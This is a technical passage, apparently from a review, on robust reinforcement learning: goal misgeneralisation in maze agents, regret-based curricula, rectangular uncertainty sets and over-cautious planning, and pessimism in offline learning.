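If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, expected-value training can therefore stop at this policy. For example, if 1 percent of training levels are revealing and the tolerance is 0.01, the mouse could pass in training and then fail almost every time in a building where the cheese is never in the corner.

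A regret-seeking adversary can show the mouse nothing but revealing levels. Since the mouse sees the whole maze, some policy goes straight to the cheese every time and has zero regret everywhere. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible then satisfies

$$\max_w R_w(\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_w R_w(\pi')+\varepsilon=\varepsilon.$$

The corner-seeking mouse can have a regret close to 1 in a revealing level, so it fails this test however rare such levels are.

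The comparison is a little unfair to expected value, because keeping regret below 0.01 in every level is much harder than keeping the average shortfall below 0.01. If 1 percent of levels are revealing, random training would have to reduce the average shortfall across all levels to 0.0001 to guarantee an average of at most 0.01 on the revealing ones. The adversary helps because it finds those levels and repeats them, so the agent gets more practice where it is going wrong.

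### What happened in the experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random training with two methods that store levels with high estimated regret. Robust prioritised level replay trains the agent on the stored levels and keeps looking for new ones at random. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels.

In the corner task, random training produced mice with the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels were revealing. At 1 percent, every regret-based method produced mice that went to the cheese, and some of these methods did so at lower percentages. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, even random training produced mice that went to the cheese at 1 percent.

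Longer training helped, as the theory predicts. In the dish task with 0.1 percent of revealing levels, random training gradually corrected the goal after more than 200 million steps. With even fewer revealing levels, 1.5 billion steps of random training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps, but that is small compared with the difference in steps.

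The theorem about expected value shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. In the standard dish task, the mouse received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When it received one copy of each, even random training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal.

Regret training worked less well when it estimated regret poorly. In a third task, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, but the revealing levels had many keys and few chests, so a mouse that had learned to hoard keys would waste time there. ACCEL did worse than random training when it estimated the best possible score from the best score so far. The mouse rarely got high scores by chance in the revealing levels, so ACCEL underestimated how much it could improve there and used those levels too little. When a separate algorithm calculated the best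 possible score exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three tasks, even with one revealing level in 100,000.

The adversary must also be able to reach revealing levels. If the original training mix contained no such levels, the methods failed unless the experimenters let ACCEL make changes that could create them, such as moving the cheese.

An appendix covers training with an adversary that minimised reward instead. For most training mixes in the corner task, about 80 percent of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The mice did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because the stored levels gave them no reward to learn from.

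All this depends on the reward being correct in the revealing levels, which are the unusual cases where designers are most likely to get it wrong. If the simulator mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in those levels, a mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret. The adversary would then repeat those levels until the mouse learned to go to the corner, whereas random training would rarely show them. A regret-seeking adversary therefore gives rare levels more influence on what the agent learns, whether their rewards are correct or mistaken.

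### Levels with nothing left to learn

Unlike the mouse, which can see its whole maze, many agents can't see everything they need. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't tell which arm has the goal. It gains 1 point for choosing correctly and loses 1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 points on average and leaves a regret of 1.

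Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where solving one earns at most 0.9 points and failing carries no penalty. Regret on these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps building T-mazes even after the agent has learned all it can from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The fault is in the minimax regret objective. An agent that guesses in T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so the objective ranks it the same either way. This happens because the largest regret comes from levels where the agent lacks the information to choose well, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

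In one experiment, an agent gained 1 point for pulling the correct one of 64 levers and lost 1 point for pulling any other. The adversary could hide which lever was correct, which raised the stakes to 10 points. Guessing when the answer was hidden had a regret of about 19.7 points, while always pulling a wrong lever when the answer was visible had a regret of only 2. Regret-based training concentrated on cases where the answer was hidden, and the agent kept guessing at random even when it could see which lever was correct.

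Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. The first round finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy. The designer then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary used, removes those levels, and trains the agent to minimise its largest regret in the rest. Further rounds repeat this until no levels remain. The original guarantee still holds because the agent's behaviour in the worst levels never changes, and no round can increase the largest regret among the remaining levels.

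With this method, the lever-pulling agent was right every time it could see the answer. In a test with simulated robots, the adversary could choose between a walking task and a guessing task. A four-legged robot trained this way scored 257 on walking, compared with −50 after ordinary regret training.

The fix is hard to apply in general because the designer must know which situations could arise in which levels. Beukman and colleagues built their tests to produce stagnation and acknowledge that stagnation has rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that existing methods estimate regret too poorly to concentrate on the levels with the highest true regret.

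### Estimating regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how good its antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimated regret is zero even if a better agent could solve it. Training a new agent to do as well as possible on every level would give a better estimate, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves much less of a fixed training budget for the agent the designer wants.

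Most later methods estimate regret in ways that take less computation. One estimate compares the best score so far on a level with the score the agent predicts for itself. Another measures how often, and by how much, the agent does better than it predicted. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The estimates tended to rise with the robot's success rate, so training spent a lot of time on levels the robot had already mastered. They suspect the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, is bad at predicting its own score.

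The evidence supports the idea of seeking regret more than the estimates of regret. Training worked very well when Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels and scored each by how often the robot failed, which closely tracks true regret on such levels. The same score did badly when there was no way to exclude unsolvable levels, because an agent always fails in those.

### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

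Rutherford and colleagues proposed a different objective, called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

A level's learnability is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The method tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains it on a mixture of these and new random levels. Selecting levels this way avoids both unsolvable levels and ones the agent has mastered, without estimating the best possible score.

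The method beat existing regret-based methods in four sets of tasks. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 new solvable levels, but the agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on the levels that each agent found hardest. Partly because of these results, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose training levels.

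Learnability has no minimax-regret guarantee, though, and the guarantee for regret-based methods is conditional. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that PAIRED's guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and that training with neural networks is unlikely to reach one. In their alternative, the adversary adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of levels and gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. They prove that training converges to a policy that small changes can't improve, though it may not be the best policy overall.

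Their proof covers adversaries that seek regret or low reward, but not ones that seek learnability. Still, they used a version of learnability in their experiments, one that also works for scores other than success or failure. They also dropped some of the proof's assumptions because the method performed better without them. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

More recent results are less favourable to learnability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested agents in mazes where a locked door can block the way to the goal, so the agent may need to find a key. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so levels that teach it to use the key are rare. Training for learnability did poorly, and level replay with the two older regret estimates did extremely poorly.

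Mead and colleagues estimate regret from how far the agent's predicted score falls from its peak during an attempt. For example, an agent that picks up the key, reaches the door and then wanders away has shown that it could have done better. Level replay with this estimate did better than all the earlier methods. A new adversary that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still, and its advantage grew in larger mazes. However, training took about four times as long.

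Learnability could also be a poor basis for choosing levels when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the corner-seeking mouse finds the cheese in 1 percent of its attempts at a revealing level. The level's learnability is about 0.01, so training would favour an ordinary maze that the mouse solves half the time, which has a learnability of 0.25. If a solution is worth 1 point, true regret reverses the order, at about 0.99 for the revealing level and 0.5 for the ordinary maze. If the mouse has never found the cheese in the revealing level, its learnability is zero. A regret estimate based on the best score so far would also be zero, but a single success would raise that estimate to nearly 1.

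## Robust planning: how the uncertainty set makes an agent too cautious

In regret-based training, the adversary builds a maze and cannot change it while the agent runs through it. Standard methods for planning in a robust Markov decision process instead let the adversary, called nature, choose the worst transition probabilities separately in every state, even if no possible world combines all of those choices. The agent may then reject a route that would go well in every world it could actually be in.

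### The robust Bellman equation

A planner for an ordinary Markov decision process gives each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, the best expected return from there on. It finds the value of a state from the values of the states that could come next. The robust version adds a minimum over what nature might do:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big]$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions over next states that the designer considers possible when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) credits this form of the equation to Garud Iyengar's 2005 work.

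To solve it, the planner starts with any guess for the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so 44 sweeps reduce that error to less than 1 percent of its original size when the discount factor is 0.9.

This works if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so the planner can find the worst case one state at a time. In the equation above, nature also chooses separately for each action. In a looser version, nature makes one choice for all the actions in a state, and the agent may then need to randomise.

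Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with an agent that has no choices and earns a reward only in its starting state. The probabilities of entering each state, summed over all the states the agent could come from, must equal 1. The worst-case transitions keep the agent away from its starting state as much as this constraint allows, and they can lower its return to a certain level only if some closed tour visits every state exactly once. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees equations like the one above.

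### Ice on both patches

Suppose a trip is worth 15 points and crosses two patches of road, exactly one of which is icy. The agent loses 10 points for crossing ice and 1 for crossing a clear patch. It doesn't know which patch is icy, but it loses 11 points either way, for a net gain of 4. Staying home yields 0, so the agent should go. An agent using plain maximin over the two possible worlds would also go.

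A planner that uses a rectangular set keeps the agent at home. With no discounting, it works backwards from the destination:

$$V(\text{patch 2})=15-10=5$$

$$V(\text{patch 1})=5-10=-5$$

$$V(\text{home})=\max(0,\,-5)=0$$

The planner has added up two worst cases that can't happen together. Each step looks reasonable by itself because either patch could be icy. The decision rule is the same in both calculations, so the excessive caution comes entirely from the uncertainty set.

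The error grows with the length of the journey. If the road has ten patches and exactly one is icy, the total penalty for the trip is 19 points. A rectangular planner puts it at 100, so it would refuse any trip worth less than 100 points.

A rectangular set is appropriate if an opponent can make any or all of the patches icy. It is less appropriate if the hazards are independent. If each of the ten patches had a 10 percent chance of being icy, independent of the others, the chance of ice on all ten would be one in ten billion.

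A designer can keep the rectangular set and make it smaller. In practice, as Grand-Clément notes, designers typically include every distribution within some distance of an estimate. Suppose the planner estimates a 50 percent chance of ice at each patch and lets nature raise it to $q$. The trip is then worth

$$15-2(1+9q)=13-18q,$$

so the agent goes if $q$ is below about 72 percent. With $q$ at 60 percent, the planner values the trip at 2.2 points, which is a valid lower bound on the true 4. But it is valid only because the two patches are never icy together. If they could be, the same calculation would send the agent on a trip that might lose 5 points.

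### Limiting how often nature deviates

Another remedy gives nature a budget. The designer specifies a normal model, such as a road with no ice, and lets nature depart from it at most $k$ times during a run. Researchers call this the "lightning does not strike twice" model. The planner keeps a separate value for each number of deviations $j$ that nature has left:

$$V_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V_j(s'),\;\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V_{j-1}(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

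The first option inside the braces is for nature to follow the normal model $\hat p$. The second is to use up one deviation, which is possible only while $j > 0$.

On the icy road, let the budget $k$ be 1. At the second patch, the rest of the trip is worth 14 points if nature has already used its deviation and 5 if it hasn't. At the first patch, nature can save its deviation, which gives 5 − 1 = 4, or use it there, which gives 14 − 10 = 4. The trip is worth 4 points either way, so the agent goes. With a budget of 2, nature can ice both patches, and the value falls back to −5.

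The planner needs $k+1$ copies of the state set, so a problem with 1,000 states and a budget of five becomes one with 6,000. This increase is often manageable. Under k-rectangularity, a more general version of the idea, the planner tracks which of nature's future choices remain possible, which requires far more copies for some uncertainty sets.

The agent must also observe each deviation, which is a harder requirement to meet. A robot can feel its wheels slide on ice. But if a deviation only raises the chance of a slip from 5 to 20 percent, one slip doesn't reveal whether nature has used its budget. Grand-Clément considers this an important limitation. The agent can also become overconfident, because once nature has used its last deviation, the agent plans as if the normal model were exactly right. For example, if the budget is one deviation, a robot would treat every road after the first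 icy patch as clear.

### Parameters that several states share

A designer who knows why the uncertainties are related can build the relationship into the model. On the icy road, let $\theta$ be 1 if the first patch is icy and 0 if the second one is. The patches then have costs of $1+9\theta$ and $10-9\theta$, which add up to 11 for either value of $\theta$. A rectangular planner wrongly sets $\theta$ to 1 at the first patch and 0 at the second, which gives a total of 20.

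*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) applies this idea to a rover on Mars that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through depends on the rover's position, in a known way, and on each channel's reliability, which is unknown. The usual method estimates a separate range for every transition. Schnitzer and colleagues instead find all the channel reliabilities consistent with every range at once.

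This lets the rover learn about places it has never visited. For example, suppose the success rate is $0.8\theta_1+0.2\theta_2$ at one position and $0.2\theta_1+0.8\theta_2$ at another, and the data put both between 70 and 80 percent. At a third position that relies equally on the two channels, the rate is the average of the other two, so it must also be between 70 and 80 percent. The usual method would allow any rate from 0 to 100 percent at the third position until the rover collected data there.

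Solving the resulting problem exactly is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use larger, rectangular sets that contain the true one. The tightest of these requires a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) for every state and action in every sweep. A looser one requires two linear programs for each distinct formula in the model, all solved before planning starts, and the loosest requires two for each parameter. Their largest rover problem has about 1.7 million states, 1,543 formulas and six parameters. For this problem, the tightest set could require millions of linear programs in each sweep, while the middle one requires 3,086 in total and the loosest requires 12.

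In their tests, the method gave substantially tighter estimates than the usual method did from the same data. It also checks the designer's assumptions. If no parameter values fit all the ranges, the assumed relationship is probably wrong, since at the confidence level they used, a correct relationship would lead to this result at most once in a thousand times.

All three sets make the agent less cautious by extracting more information from the data, but they still let nature pick different parameter values in different states, and so combine incompatible worst cases. On the icy road, the data don't narrow down $\theta$ at all, so the agent would stay at home with any of the three sets.

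Grand-Clément proves a related result about factor models, in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. Nature chooses each factor once, and the choice applies in every state. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case is exactly the same as for the enclosing rectangular set. This is because the worst version of a factor is the one that makes low-value states most likely, and that version is the same wherever the agent is. If rewards do depend on the next state, the worst case can be less severe than for the rectangular set, but finding it is NP-hard even with a single factor.

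### A model that stays fixed

Nature has less power if it must choose one model at the start and keep to it. In the earlier example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent whose policy depends only on its current state gets its best worst-case return, 2.37, by tossing a coin every time. An agent that tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up and then always takes the better action gets 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If nature could change $p$ in every round, the agent could not use the first result to predict the next one, and 2.37 would again be the most it could guarantee.

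Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, extend this to agents that run indefinitely and care about their average reward per step. Let $g_p(\pi)$ be the long-run average of policy $\pi$ under model $p$. They prove that, if the agent can always get back from its mistakes,

$$\sup_\pi\inf_{p}g_p(\pi)=\inf_{p}\sup_\pi g_p(\pi),$$

where "sup" is the counterpart of "inf", the least upper bound. On the left, the agent has to choose its policy without knowing the model. On the right, it knows the model. In the long run, not knowing the model therefore doesn't reduce the average reward that the agent can guarantee. Any learning method whose total regret grows more slowly than time achieves this, with no need for a rectangular set or a robust Bellman equation.

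An agent can lose a lot even if its long-run average looks good. If regret grows as the square root of time, an agent could be about 100 points behind after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points behind after a million, because it never stops exploring. Wang and Si propose a policy that starts with the best response to the worst model and keeps testing whether its observations fit that model. If they don't, it switches to an ordinary learning method for a while. The policy's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The designer still has to find the worst model, which may be difficult, and the guarantee fails if the world contains traps.

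### Parameters that change slowly

Many real quantities change gradually, such as the wear on a robot's joints or the traffic on a road over an hour. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) let an adversary change the model's parameters at every step, but by at most $L$. Their example is a pendulum of unknown mass and length. A rectangular adversary could make it heavy at one moment and light at the next, whereas theirs has to change it gradually.

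On the icy road, suppose $\theta$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 but can change by at most $L$ between the two patches. The penalties on the trip then total at most $11+9L$ points, so its value is at least $4-9L$. If $L$ is 0.1, the trip is worth at least 3.1 points and the agent goes. If $L$ is 1, the limit has no effect, so the uncertainty set is rectangular and the worst-case value is −5.

Zouitine and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots: a four-legged ant, a two-legged half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each had three uncertain parameters, such as ground friction and torso mass. Each parameter was scaled from 0 to 1, and the adversary could change it by at most 0.001 per step, so moving a parameter across its full range took an entire run of 1,000 steps.

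They added this limit to two existing methods that train an agent against an adversary, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and the later M2TD3. They compared the results with TD3, a standard method that trains with the default parameters, and with training on random parameters. After five million training steps, they tested each agent against a newly trained slow adversary and on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings. The table gives averages over the five robots and ten training runs, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1.

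| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed setting | Average over fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random parameters | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with slow adversary | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2TD3 with slow adversary | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| The same, with the agent seeing the parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Slowing the adversary nearly tripled M2TD3's average improvement over TD3 without lowering its overall worst-case score. In the ant's worst fixed setting, however, the score fell from 2,323 points with ordinary M2TD3 to −271 with the slow adversary, while the ant's average rose from 5,577 to 7,367. Part of the difference between the two versions may also come from the software, because Zouitine and colleagues simplified M2TD3 when they limited the adversary's speed.

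On all five robots, agents trained on random parameters had a higher average score than those trained with ordinary M2TD3. They did about as well as agents trained using RARL with the slow adversary, except in the worst fixed settings, where their overall score was lower. An adversary that can change very little during a run may not differ much from random variation.

The limit added little computation. Training took about 16 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 14 for TD3, 16 for ordinary M2TD3 and 18 for RARL. But the designer needs a simulator in which the adversary can set the parameters directly. The proof that planning converges also assumes that the agent can see the current parameters. If it can't, a good policy may have to depend on what happened earlier, and the proof no longer applies.

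### Adversaries that are too strong

In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL, which trains a simulated robot while a second learner applies destabilising forces to it. They reported that these robots did better than conventionally trained ones even when nothing was pushing them. The results were much more mixed in tests by Zouitine and colleagues, where the adversary changed masses and friction instead.

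| Robot | Worst setting, TD3 | Worst setting, RARL | Average, TD3 | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 960 | 2,600 | 4,651 |
| Half-cheetah | −546 | −212 | 2,351 | 207 |
| Hopper | 69 | 170 | 733 | 276 |
| Humanoid | 64,577 | 67,822 | 100,533 | 104,765 |
| Walker | 114 | 360 | 2,965 | 2,493 |

RARL improved the worst case for every robot, and it also greatly improved the ant's average. But the half-cheetah gained 334 points in its worst setting and lost more than 2,100 on average. It earns its reward mainly by running forward, so its average of 207 points over 1,000 steps means it made very little progress. We can't tell from the score whether it stood still, moved forward slowly or thrashed about in place.

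This result seems to reflect a failure to learn as well as excessive caution. M2TD3 also trains against an unrestricted adversary, and it beat RARL in the worst fixed setting for all five robots, so policies with better worst cases existed and RARL failed to find them. The hopping robot in the PAIRED experiments had a similar problem, with its reward falling to zero once its adversary had unlimited strength.

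Against an unrestricted adversary, letting the agent see the parameters didn't help either. RARL agents that could see them averaged −1.04 on the scale where TD3 scores 0, below the −0.30 of those that couldn't. Knowing the current friction is of little use to an agent that expects it to change completely at the next step. With the slow adversary, agents that could see the parameters averaged 2.66.

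Planning is even more pessimistic when the agent prepares for the unluckiest possible run, as in the method Gaskett tested near a simulated cliff. If any step might end in a fall, a path along the edge and a path well away from it have the same worst case. The agent then has no reason to prefer the safer path, so it isn't even reliably cautious.

### Freezing in a crowd

A robot can also combine incompatible worst cases when it predicts what people will do. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot stops in a crowd or makes needless evasive manoeuvres because its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe.

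Excessive caution can arise when a planner predicts each pedestrian separately and its uncertainty grows with time. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, and the uncertainty about each one's position grows by 20 centimetres per second to either side. After five seconds, each person could be anywhere in a band 2 metres wide. If the bands lie side by side, they fill the corridor, so a robot that must avoid every possible position has no path left, even though the two people could never fill the corridor at once.

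A planner like this may use ordinary probabilities rather than maximin. But when it rules out every place where pedestrians could plausibly be, it treats them much as a rectangular planner treats patches of ice.

Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions of each individual wouldn't be enough. In a dense crowd, even a perfect forecast of where people would walk if the robot weren't there may leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, using a coupled model in which each person's movement depends on what the others and the robot do. The planner could then expect people to step aside a little as the robot approached. But this can make the robot too bold if someone hasn't seen it coming.

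### When a cautious agent still reaches its goal

Rectangular sets don't always lead to inaction. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, trained agents to cross a four-by-six grid. Reaching the target earned 1 point, landing on a brown square lost 1 point and sent the agent back to the start, and every other step lost 0.1 points. The agents also had to keep their expected total of safety violations, such as landing on a brown square or leaving the grid, below 0.2.

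During training, every move took the agent where it intended to go. In the test, the floor was slippery, so a move could take it somewhere else. An agent trained without allowing for slips took the shortest path, which risked breaking the safety limit. The robust agent planned for the worst transitions within a small distance of the training ones. It kept moving, but took a longer path that stayed within the limit even in the worst case.

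The rewards and the layout of the grid both help explain why. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ma and colleagues used, an agent that wandered forever would lose 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so staying away from the target carried a large penalty. The grid also had a safe route to the target. On the icy road, by contrast, staying at home carries no penalty and the only route crosses both patches, so a rectangular planner has no reason to set out.

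## Pessimism about limited data and learned rewards

A robust planner allows for errors in its model of how actions lead to new situations. An agent can also misjudge how good its options are, because it has little data about some of them or because it learned its reward from imperfect human judgments. These errors do more harm when the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, so a common remedy is to lower the estimates for the options it knows least about. Moderate reductions work well, but excessive ones can make the agent perform worse than the policy it learned from.

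### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten actions are each worth 5 points, and the agent's estimate of each one is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The estimates are right on average. But the chance that all ten are too low is only one in 1,024, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will almost always expect 6 points and get 5. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

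Overrating an action does no harm when all the actions are equally good, but it can be very harmful when the agent knows least about the bad ones. An agent that can experiment will try an overrated action and learn from the result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, so it can't try the action to check its estimate.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions that each return a reward of 1 or 0. The one good action returns 1 on 99 percent of tries, and the 999 bad actions each return 1 on 1 percent of tries. The dataset contains 10,000 tries of the good action and one try of each bad action. About ten bad actions can be expected to have returned 1 on their only try, so their average reward in the dataset is 1. The good action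 will almost certainly have returned 0 at least once, so its average will be lower. An agent that picks the action with the highest average therefore picks a bad one, despite having far more data on the good one.

### Overestimates, underestimates and the pessimism parameter

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that shows why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\hat V(\pi)$ the agent's estimate, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

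$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big\{[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)]+[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)]\Big\}+\max_\pi\big[\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big].$$

The first part is small if there is at least one good policy that the agent doesn't greatly underestimate, but the second part is small only if the agent doesn't greatly overestimate any policy. In the example with 1,000 actions, the first part is close to 0 and the second is 0.99, because a lucky bad action looks certain to give a reward but gives one only 1 percent of the time. The agent's actual loss is 0.98.

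Pessimism accepts more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates. For simple choices like these, a standard method subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries $n$ grows:

$$\text{score}=\text{average}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The pessimism parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). With $\alpha=1$, the score is a lower bound on the action's true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table sets $\delta$ to one in a million and adds two more actions, one promising and one mediocre.

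| | Average | Tries | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Lucky bad action | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.31 | −1.63 |
| Promising action | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Mediocre action | 0.30 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Either level of pessimism prevents the agent from choosing the lucky bad action over the good one. But full pessimism also makes the agent choose the mediocre action over the promising one. An expected-value agent that initially thought every success rate equally likely would estimate the promising action's success rate at 6/7, or about 86 percent. The penalty has to differ between options, because subtracting the same amount from every score would never change the choice.

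For whole policies, let $\mu(\pi)$ be a limit on the error in the agent's estimate of $\pi$. Buckman and colleagues show that, with high probability, the agent's shortfall is at most

$$\min_\pi\Big\{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,\mu(\pi)\Big\}+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi\mu(\pi).$$

Suppose the data determine the best policy's value to within 0.05, but the least familiar policy's only to within 0.9. The bound is then at most 0.95 without pessimism and 0.10 with full pessimism. Full pessimism removes the term for the least familiar policy, so the dataset has to be informative about only one good policy instead of every policy. The agent is then solving a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set comes from the data.

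Buckman and colleagues say that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. This doesn't follow from their bound, which never gets worse as $\alpha$ rises. But the bound is for the worst case, and an agent with an excellent worst-case guarantee can still often pass up something better, as with the promising action.

### When the penalty is too strong

Measuring a neural network's uncertainty is hard, so many methods instead penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to predict the return from each action. It also lowers the predictions for actions the network rates highly and raises those for actions in the data. The agent therefore chooses an unfamiliar action only if the rest of the data strongly supports it.

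Buckman and colleagues count conservative Q-learning among the methods that penalise departures from the data. They warn that such methods may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data, because the penalty doesn't shrink as the agent learns more. In their idealised version with a discount factor of 0.99, any $\alpha$ of 0.01 or more makes the agent copy the data. They also tested a neural version on four simplified Atari games, where it usually copied good players well and improved somewhat on weaker ones. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on copying, while an agent without a penalty played almost perfectly when the data included a moderate share of random moves.

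Taking the lowest of several estimates can also make an agent too cautious. A method called SAC-N trains several networks on the same data and values each action at their lowest prediction. Suppose one network values going left at 10 and going right at 2, while another gives the opposite values. SAC-N values both directions at 2, so it would prefer a safe action worth 3. But a coin toss between left and right is worth 6 on average by either network's estimates. SAC-N has combined two worst cases that can't both be true, as a rectangular planner does when it puts ice on both patches of road.

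*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces the separate minimums with a worst case over an ellipsoid. This is an oval region around the networks' average prediction that covers 90 percent of their predictions. The paper tests both methods on data from risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse policies. The table shows scores averaged over the three policy types, on a scale where a reference policy scores 100.

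| Task | Recorded steps | Policy that collected the data | Lowest estimate (SAC-N) | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 1,000 | 89 | 69 | 97 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10,000 | 89 | 93 | 101 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 100,000 | 89 | 98 | 104 |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 90 | 76 | 79 |
| Balancing a pole | 10,000 | 90 | 96 | 100 |

With 1,000 steps of landing data, SAC-N scored 20 points below the policy that collected the data, while the milder method scored 8 points above it. The gap between the methods narrowed with more data. With 1,000 steps on the pole task, neither method matched the policy that collected the data, so a better-shaped uncertainty set can't always make up for a lack of data.

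The size of the ellipsoid mattered too. In RiverSwim, a small test problem, agents trained on the smallest dataset scored 55 when the ellipsoid covered all the networks' predictions and 60 when it covered 90 percent. SAC-N scored 47. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that the smaller ellipsoid helps by leaving out the occasional network whose predictions are unusually low.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

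Pessimism can also produce good behaviour when the rewards in the data are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards with zeros or random numbers, or multiplied them by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five methods. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. On several datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards hopped better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

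The result comes from how the data were collected. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the longest recordings showed the best hopping. Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the data when they used wrong rewards. A fall then led to states the agent had no data on, which a pessimistic agent assumes are terrible. Suppose the wrong reward is −1 for every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100. If the agent values states outside the data at −200, it will keep hopping.

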